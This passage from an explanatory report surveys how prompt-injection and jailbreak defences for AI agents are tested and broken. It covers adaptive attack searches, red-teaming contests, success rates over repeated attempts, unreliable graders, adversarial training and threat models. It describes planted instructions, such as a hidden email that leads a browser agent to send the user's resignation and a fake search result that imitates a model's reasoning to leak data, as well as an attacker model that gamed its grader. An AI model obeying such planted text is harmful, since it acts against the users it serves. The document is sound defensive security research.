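1. A language model proposes new attack messages after seeing some earlier ones and how they did.
2. Software runs the defended agent on each message. A second language model rates from 1 to 10 how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted.
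3. The software keeps the most promising messages, along with some varied ones so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea.
4. The cycle repeats until an attack succeeds or the agent has been run 800 times.

The rating in the second step guides the search, which would be little better than guesswork if the attacker learned only whether each message had succeeded. For other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for messages that came closer to success.

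The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the customer's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the material rather than the customer, so MELON flags it. The search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without any information about the defence. When the researchers described the defence to the attacking model, it soon found planted instructions that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

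The next table gives results, as percentages, for two 2025 models used as agents on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The "tasks completed" column shows how useful the Gemini agent remained.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
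| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The table has no column for the static attack on GPT-5 mini because every entry would be zero, even with no defence. Anyone who tested a new filter on that model with the static attack would have reported perfect security, but the result would have been the same without the filter. The search, however, broke the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios.

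PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini but reduced the search's success on GPT-5 mini from 75 to 47 percent without making the agent less useful. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 mini as well, though they didn't run one.

They left out CaMeL and other systems that choose their actions before reading untrusted text, because in most of these scenarios the attack couldn't succeed however long the search ran. The twelve failures are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but not against limits that ordinary software enforces.

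### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to encounter while working, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one of these, while the search succeeded on 69 percent, with up to 800 runs on each.

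The 100 percent figure pools attempts by hundreds of people, while the search had one try per scenario, so the two results don't quite compare a person with a machine. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. The pooled figure still matters to an operator, who has to worry about whoever succeeds first.

The paper's breakdown by challenge is harder to reconcile with a perfect record, because it lists a 0.0 percent success rate for three of the defended agents. Rounding may explain some of this. The contest's scoring was also stricter than the main comparison's, because the agent had to finish the customer's task as well as the attacker's.

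The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes a later, larger contest run by the security firm Gray Swan in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and broke all of them at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks on weak models seldom worked on robust ones. So a static test set built from attacks on last year's models will probably make this year's look safer than they are.

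### Whether an attack exists, and what it costs

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They say they want to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. Assuming such a strong attacker is an old convention in security, closely related to Kerckhoffs's principle.

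The convention makes sense for a published claim that a defence stops prompt injection, because attack methods take less effort over time and people share them. Once someone finds a message that works, others can copy it without repeating the search. If a developer reports only that a weak attacker failed, the operator learns little about whether the defence will still work next year.

But the operator may have to choose among imperfect options, and a standard that all twelve defences fail doesn't help her choose. Similarly, an expert with enough time can open any safe, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

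In one scenario of their contest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent succeeded with it. So although MELON was "broken", an attacker needed perhaps 28 times as many attempts. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the success rate was 1.9 percent without MELON and 2.4 percent with it. In another scenario, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. These comparisons are rough, because contestants varied in skill and kept resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

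The choice of standard hardly matters for most of the twelve defences, because they were easy to break. When the automated search succeeded on AgentDojo, it needed a median of 13 to 110 runs, depending on the model and defence. These attackers did have unusual help, since the search had access to a filter's confidence score and contestants could read the agent's reasoning. A stranger who emails the mail assistant may get no feedback at all. An attacker with less feedback would need more attempts, but the paper doesn't measure how many more.

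### Success by number of attempts

A tester can show how much effort an attack takes by plotting its success rate against the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) helped establish that success against language models keeps rising with more attempts. Jones and colleagues have used the elicitation probabilities of failed queries to decide which of several attacking models should get more computing time.

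In January 2025, CAISI measured the effect on agents by testing a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known prompt injections well. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, according to CAISI's *Technical Blog*. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on those other tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and chat settings.

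CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times for five of the attacker's goals, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to deleting files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates varied widely, so the average was a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do.

Anthropic has since published attack success rates by number of attempts for several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's test results for that model, and VentureBeat reports Claude Opus 4.6's results from February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 5 and its predecessor. The last column of the table gives the rate expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

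| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
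| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured success rates rise more slowly than the independence formula predicts, most clearly over long runs of attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are harder than others, so the attacker breaks the easy ones early and later attempts go into the hard ones. If the curve flattens, the remaining scenarios may be safe, or this attacker may have run out of new attacks to try, and the curve doesn't show which. Each point on the curve is a lower bound on the success rate the best attacker could achieve with that many attempts.

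The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. On the screen-based test above, extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1 percent. The operator should look for a test that resembles her own assistant and estimate how many attempts an attacker could make before she noticed and blocked him.

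Extrapolating an attack's success rate beyond the number of attempts tested is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the rise in success with more attempts isn't a clean power law, although researchers have often described it as one, which would make it easy to extrapolate. The paper also suggests that the faster growth another group saw at high numbers of attempts came from the limited size of the datasets. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that a defence that makes random choices can become more vulnerable to repeated attacks, because each repeat gives the attacker another chance of a favourable draw.

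### Figures that look comparable

Developers report attack success rates in ways that are easy to misread. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, but it reported the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded. With improved safeguards, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. If all the successful attempts were concentrated in a few environments, the attacker might have succeeded in as few as 1.4 percent of environments. If they were independent and evenly spread, it would have succeeded at least once in about three-quarters of them.

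TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77 percent of the time in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports 20.0 percent for the same model, but the figures don't conflict because Anthropic's allows 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 44 percent of the time, so if anything the attacks in Anthropic's test were weaker or more alike. VentureBeat makes a similar point about an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Its score of 0.963 measured resistance to known attacks in one setting, so it shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's figures for attackers who adapted as they went.

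A result of zero successful attacks is easy to over-read. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/*n* rule, if the scenarios were random and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. The result is impressive compared with those of earlier models, but that limit would apply only to the attacker Anthropic used, and a different one may do better.

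### Deciding what counts as a success

All these figures assume the tester can recognise a successful attack. This is easy with image classifiers, since the label is either right or wrong, but with jailbreaks somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. There are so many answers that testers usually give this job to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such graders. Many of them count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. An attack can also fool the grader as well as the model. And if a defence includes a filter that resembles the grader, the defence will score almost perfectly, because the filter and the grader miss the same harmful answers.

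The error can be large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that gave a model unchanged harmful requests many times. The attack appeared to succeed on 100 percent of the requests when the grader looked only for refusal phrases, on 50 percent when a language model graded the same answers, and on about 42 percent in an informal check by hand. The paper also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could change which of two attacks looked stronger.

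Graders' mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags 1 in 100 of its answers as harmful. After 100 attempts at each request, the attack would appear to have succeeded on about 63 percent of requests. A tester who plots success rate against the number of attempts should check the successes by hand, especially those that appear only after many tries.

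An automated attacker will exploit a poor grader even if nobody intends it to. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model print a chosen phrase. Because models tend to echo what they have just read, the attacker learned to repeat the phrase over and over in the planted text. This raised the score but provided no evidence about the defence, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

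Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images, because an attacker can change an image in tiny steps along the gradient but can change text only in discrete jumps. Rando and colleagues note that the strongest attacks on language models often come from people, whereas automated methods surpassed people at attacking image classifiers long ago. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

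Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacks against language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. Others argue that new models are harder to attack than old ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in average cases, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fall somewhere between these positions. Cutting an attacker's chance of success over 15 attempts from 5.5 to 2.0 percent is a real gain against people who stop there, but it doesn't show what a longer search would find.

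Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to measure progress work on narrower problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks that may add only a fixed-length prefix. Prompt injection is already closer to this than jailbreaking is, because software can often check whether an attack worked. The operator can compare the mail assistant's log with what the customer asked for to see whether it sent a message it shouldn't have. These automatic checks still make mistakes, and the organisers of the 2025 contest needed human judges to settle appeals. An operator who also wants to count misleading summaries still needs a grader.

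## Training against the failures that are found

Once testers have found messages that make the mail assistant delete files, the operator can train the assistant on them. Training a model on inputs found to make it fail is called adversarial training. It usually works well against the attack that produced those inputs. But in most of the experiments below, a new attacker then found other inputs that made the model fail, often with a small fraction of the computing power used on the defended model.

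### The loop and its objective

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. An attacker searches for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. A person or a program works out the right response to each one.
3. The developer trains the model on these inputs, mixed with ordinary examples so that it keeps its usual skills.
4. The attacker starts again on the updated model.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop as a single objective for image classifiers:

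min over θ of E[max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)], with the maximum over all δ in Δ, for (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

Here θ is the model's weights, Δ is again the set of permitted changes, and the expression being minimized is the expected adversarial loss. The attacker tries to reach the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the expected loss as small as possible.

A search called projected gradient descent approximates the permitted change to a picture that raises the network's loss the most. It starts from a random permitted change and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now changed by more than the limit, the search moves it back to the limit. The search repeats these steps several times, and the developer then trains the network on the altered picture with its correct label.

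If the search always found the true maximum, and training brought the adversarial loss close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the network. In practice, developers can't be sure that the search finds the maximum, and they haven't brought the loss close to zero. Mądry and colleagues checked the search on several pictures, starting it from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. They couldn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Their best networks had a robust accuracy of more than 89 percent on handwritten digits, but only 46 percent on CIFAR-10.

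The training objective covers only changes in Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. A network trained against small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture, because the attacks used in training didn't include rotations.

This problem is worse for language models, because nobody can neatly define the set of possible attacks or search it thoroughly. The maximum then covers only the attacks that the attacker in the loop produces. Suppose the operator trains the assistant on 5,000 planted instructions, all written in urgent language. The assistant might learn that only the customer may give it orders, or it might learn to distrust urgency. Either lesson would fix all 5,000 failures, but only the first would help against an attacker who writes calmly. Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training against known attacks.

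*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports figures for how well the protection carries over. It describes a language model trained in a game against an attacking model, with a focus on jailbreaks that a person could read. The table gives attack success rates for four adaptive attacks. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's gradients to build a string that is usually gibberish.

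| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Training cut the success rates of the three readable attacks to between a sixth and a fifth of their previous levels, but it cut GCG's only to about two-fifths. The protection therefore extended to attacks outside the training loop, but it was weaker against GCG, which least resembled the attacks used in training.

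### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker usually can't edit a robot's sensor readings, but he may be able to control another robot that the first one can see. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this on simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. Other researchers had trained these robots by self-play, which is already a kind of adversarial training because each policy practises against versions of an opponent that is learning to beat it.

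Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. The researchers could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's total.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games. The adversary won 86 percent, although it just lay on the ground in a contorted position. The runner fell over without touching it.

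The adversary won because of what the runner observed. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of its games. When they hid a normal blocker's position, the blocker's win rate rose to 78 percent. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games.

The method did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The method also did poorly when the players were four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an adversary to arrange.

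Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10 percent. The runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker unless the training also included games against one. Even then, the normal blocker's win rate rose by about nine points, to 57 percent.

When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying where the runners would trip over them. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, since the retrained runners apparently no longer fell over just from seeing an opponent on the ground. They thought that more rounds with more varied opponents might protect the runners further.

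### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots were clumsy, so a more capable policy might not have their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the suggested moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

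The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its trainers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. They used this access to predict KataGo's replies during the adversary's search.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

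So the researchers trained a second adversary against patched KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The table gives its results against unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

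At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

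The same adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals would easily beat those amateurs. No single scale of strength can rank all these players. KataGo's reputation rests on its average results against opponents who try to play good Go, which are a separate property from its results against its worst opponent. The two are related, since deeper search improved both, but KataGo could be far better than any human on average against such opponents and still lose most of its games to its worst one.

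A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

### Three defences for Go

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where such a capture was under way. The adversary's wins fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one of the newer versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, after which it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

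Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and grown. The second was a longer loop of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.

The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which does not have that restriction. With enough search, it played at about the level of the best humans.

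The table gives the results. Every adversary in it captured rings, apart from the one in the first row.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's search, in visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | One with a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The last one in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
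| KataGo after nine rounds | One from outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same one from outside | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The new trick gets KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo plays as if it could then recapture, but Go forbids repeating an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. Training this adversary took 6 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary trained outside the nine-round loop took less than 5 percent, and the last one trained inside it took 26 percent.

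The nine-round program learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few percent of those games when it used a reasonable amount of search. It also had some protection against the new adversary, whose win rate fell sharply when the program searched more deeply. But the 42 percent in the fourth row, at 16 times that depth, means the weakness remained.

The rings in these games differ in size, in position and in the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences, and one explanation of the defence covers every ring. KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch, even though rings had decided many of its training games. The vision transformer also lost games this way, which suggests that the network design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same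 way and so is unlikely to try capturing one.

The nine-round loop also gave the researchers a reason for optimism, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. Since defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, a developer with a much faster way of producing varied attacks might eventually cover them all. The newest KataGo version they tested was from May 2024, and later versions may have improved.

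How far the result extends beyond Go is debatable. Tseng and colleagues consider Go an easy case because the program is superhuman, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing robustly shouldn't require playing worse. If they are right, defences for a mail assistant should be harder to build. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and both groups studied programs trained in similar ways.

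### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training on a task where only people could judge a failure, unlike Go, where software can tell who won. The researchers, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a language model that continues stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes.

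Ziegler et al. (2022) trained a classifier to detect injuries in about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased the contractors' examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much they lowered the score.

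The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one injury that got past the classifier.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training therefore roughly doubled the time an attack took, while the tool cut that time by a third or more. A contractor with the tool could break the final classifier almost as quickly as a contractor without it could break the first classifier.

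Training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. Among 100,033 random excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, and the classifier between the first two rounds of attack missed three. Ziegler and colleagues point out that these counts are too small to determine whether one classifier is better than another.

The failure rate was low mainly because the researchers set the final classifier to block any excerpt to which it gave more than a 0.18 percent chance of containing an injury. This also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The mail assistant's operator couldn't do this as easily, because her customers would notice if the assistant ignored a quarter of their requests.

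The team first announced the project as progress towards techniques that could make a dangerous failure of future AI systems much less likely. A few months later, they wrote that the announcement had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes, one of them had used the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to let it through.

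They also offered a less favourable explanation for the doubled attack times. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without getting much better at recognising injuries. The contractors tended to reuse a few simple tactics and to write borderline injuries, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. They seldom had to change tactics, because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The team thought a larger model and more frequent updates might have done better, so they didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

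### Agents trained against automated attackers

The contractors produced fewer than 5,000 training examples with the tool. Developers now use language models to produce far more attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such system for an agent that operates a web browser on a user's behalf.

OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the browser agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one example, the attacker placed an email with a hidden instruction in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

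OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all users. It did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after the training, so outsiders can't judge how much the training helped. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams.

By July 2026, OpenAI had scaled this up considerably. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that trains at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each round goes roughly as follows:

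1. Software picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack. The goal might be to send a secret key to an outside address, and the place might be a single search result.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it, as often as its budget allows.
3. Software checks that the final attack obeys the rules, for example by changing only the permitted text. An attack that breaks them earns no reward.
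4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models.

The defender's reward has to include task performance, since an agent that refuses to do anything would resist every attack. Using many defenders keeps the attacker from specialising in the quirks of one. The Go loop lacked this protection because it trained one adversary and one program against each other.

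GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It succeeded more often than the human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 contest, which differed from its training tasks. In one attack, it wrote a fake search result that imitated the defending model's reasoning and cited a made-up policy. The defender treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

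OpenAI has used predecessors of GPT-Red to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection so far, but they also write that robustness "remains far from solved". Tests by others are more informative, because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red. Anthropic measured a 20 percent attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts. Anthropic is a competitor, but it used an attacker that OpenAI didn't train against.

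Patching the software around a policy can lead to the same kind of contest. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes AI agents that took turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defences for it. When the defending side limited how fast reported values could change, the attacking side falsified the readings slowly enough to stay within the limits.

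Without a defence, the robot failed in 30 of 40 runs under attack. The researchers also did 120 runs with both an attack and a defence. In 90 of these, they used attacks that had defeated the undefended robot, and the defences prevented failure in only 11. In the other 30, they used attacks that the undefended robot had withstood, but the defended robot reached its goal in only 14. The defences caused no problems without an attack, but they may have made things worse in these 30 runs.

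### Fewer failures or better-hidden ones

After adversarial training, the original attack nearly always succeeds less often. This may be because the policy has fewer failures, or because its remaining failures are ones that the attack doesn't find. Suppose 1,000 kinds of message can make the mail assistant delete files, and the operator's attack can generate 900 of them. If training fixes those 900, the attack's success rate falls to zero. It would also fall to zero if the attack could generate all 1,000 and training fixed them all, so the operator can't tell from the success rate whether 100 kinds of message still work.

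A developer can learn more about whether training fixed a weakness by testing the program against an attacker that took no part in the training and works differently. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to capture rings. It still learned to capture them, which suggests that rings were still the program's main weakness. If it had found only unrelated tricks that were hard to find, that would have been some evidence that training had fixed the weakness.

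Another check is to try the new attacks on the old policy. If they work only on the new policy, training has replaced old failures with new ones. Examples that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, while the final classifier caught most examples written against its predecessors. This suggests that training removed some failures and added few new ones, at least among the kinds of examples the contractors wrote.

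The operator should also measure failures on ordinary mail, using guided sampling if they are too rare for a random test. If the policy has learned a general rule, it should make fewer ordinary mistakes of the same type, but if it has learned to spot the attacker's style, the failure rate may not change. The injury experiment appeared to show no change, but its counts are too small to be conclusive.

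She can test directly whether the assistant has only learned to distrust a certain style. Her testers could rewrite successful attacks as calm, everyday notes that ask for the same things, and write harmless messages that look like attacks, such as a security newsletter that quotes one. An assistant that has learned to take orders only from its customer will handle both correctly, but one that has learned to distrust a style will obey the calm notes and ignore the customer's legitimate instructions when they are written in that style.

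None of these checks can count the failures that remain. Tseng and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring robustness as the computing power someone needs to train an adversary that wins. By that measure, making failures harder to find is an improvement. If each attack on the mail assistant earns a thief $50 and training raises the cost of finding one from $10 to $1,000, most thieves will give up, unless they can reuse one attack on many customers. This measure is a poor one where a single failure would be unacceptable, or where a failure can occur without anyone looking for it.

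Attackers also always get to respond last, because a developer has to release something that they can then study. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites planted instructions until they get past a given defence, therefore treats retraining as no obstacle in principle. If a developer trains a filter on the benchmark's attacks, the same search can be run again on the new filter. The defences that held up best in AutoDojo's tests, including CaMeL, don't depend on recognising malicious text.

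Training can also leave the operator with fewer useful tests. Once she trains the assistant on an attack, it is safer against that attack, but she can learn little from the attack about how the assistant would handle others. She therefore has reason to keep at least one good attacker's attacks out of the training set. If that attacker finds a serious failure, she will want to train on it, and she will then need a different attacker to test whether the training worked.

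## Threat models and the ways they go wrong

Before the operator tests the mail assistant again, she has to decide which attackers her testers should imitate. She does this by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack the assistant, what they want and what they can do. If the description doesn't match the real attackers, even a well-run test can lead her to the wrong decision.

### The five parts of a threat model

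The table writes out a threat model for one thief who might attack the mail assistant.

| Part | What it covers | The thief |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants to happen | The assistant emails him a customer's bank statement |
| Knowledge | What he knows before he starts | The assistant's tools, its standing instructions and how its filter works, but not the model's weights |
| Access | What he can reach and observe | He can email any customer, and he can open an account and watch the assistant handle his own mail |
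| Permitted changes | What he can alter | Everything in his own messages, but nothing in the customer's requests or other people's mail |
| Budget | What he can spend | $500 and 1,000 messages |

Abdelnabi and colleagues made somewhat different choices for the LLMail-Inject contest. They told contestants how each defence worked and, after every attempt, which steps of the attack had succeeded, but didn't show them the assistant's reply. The organisers also kept the exact name of the send-mail tool secret and added random characters to it so that nobody could guess it. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a filter for email assistants, also assumes that the attacker lacks the weights, but it assumes he can see how the system responds and improve his messages accordingly. For the mail assistant, this is realistic only if the attacker practises on an account of his own.

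Changing one part of the threat model can change which test the operator should run, as the next table shows.

| Part changed | New assumption | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | He wants to make the assistant useless to its customers | Count how many of the customers' own tasks it completes while hostile messages are in the inbox |
| Knowledge | He has never heard of this assistant and sends attacks he copied from the internet | Run a list of attacks already in circulation |
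| Access | He can't open an account and never learns what happened | Develop attacks on a different assistant, then send each one once |
| Permitted changes | He controls only the reference line on a bank transfer, which the customer's bank quotes in an email | Search for attacks short enough to fit on that line |
| Budget | The mail provider blocks him after three messages | Measure success within three attempts |

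The contest also varied the attacker's access. At the easier levels, his message always reached the model. At the harder ones, software first picked the ten messages most relevant to the customer's question, so he also had to write a message it would pick. A tester who pastes attacks straight into the model's input skips this step and will overestimate how often such attacks succeed.

### Attackers who may change only a little

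A research field can settle on a threat model that fits hardly any real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this had happened in work on adversarial examples. They examined papers that proposed defences for image classifiers and gave security as the reason. Well over fifty of these papers used much the same threat model, in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result.

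Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to work this way. They sorted attackers into five classes by what each has to produce.

| Class | What the attacker must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
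| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
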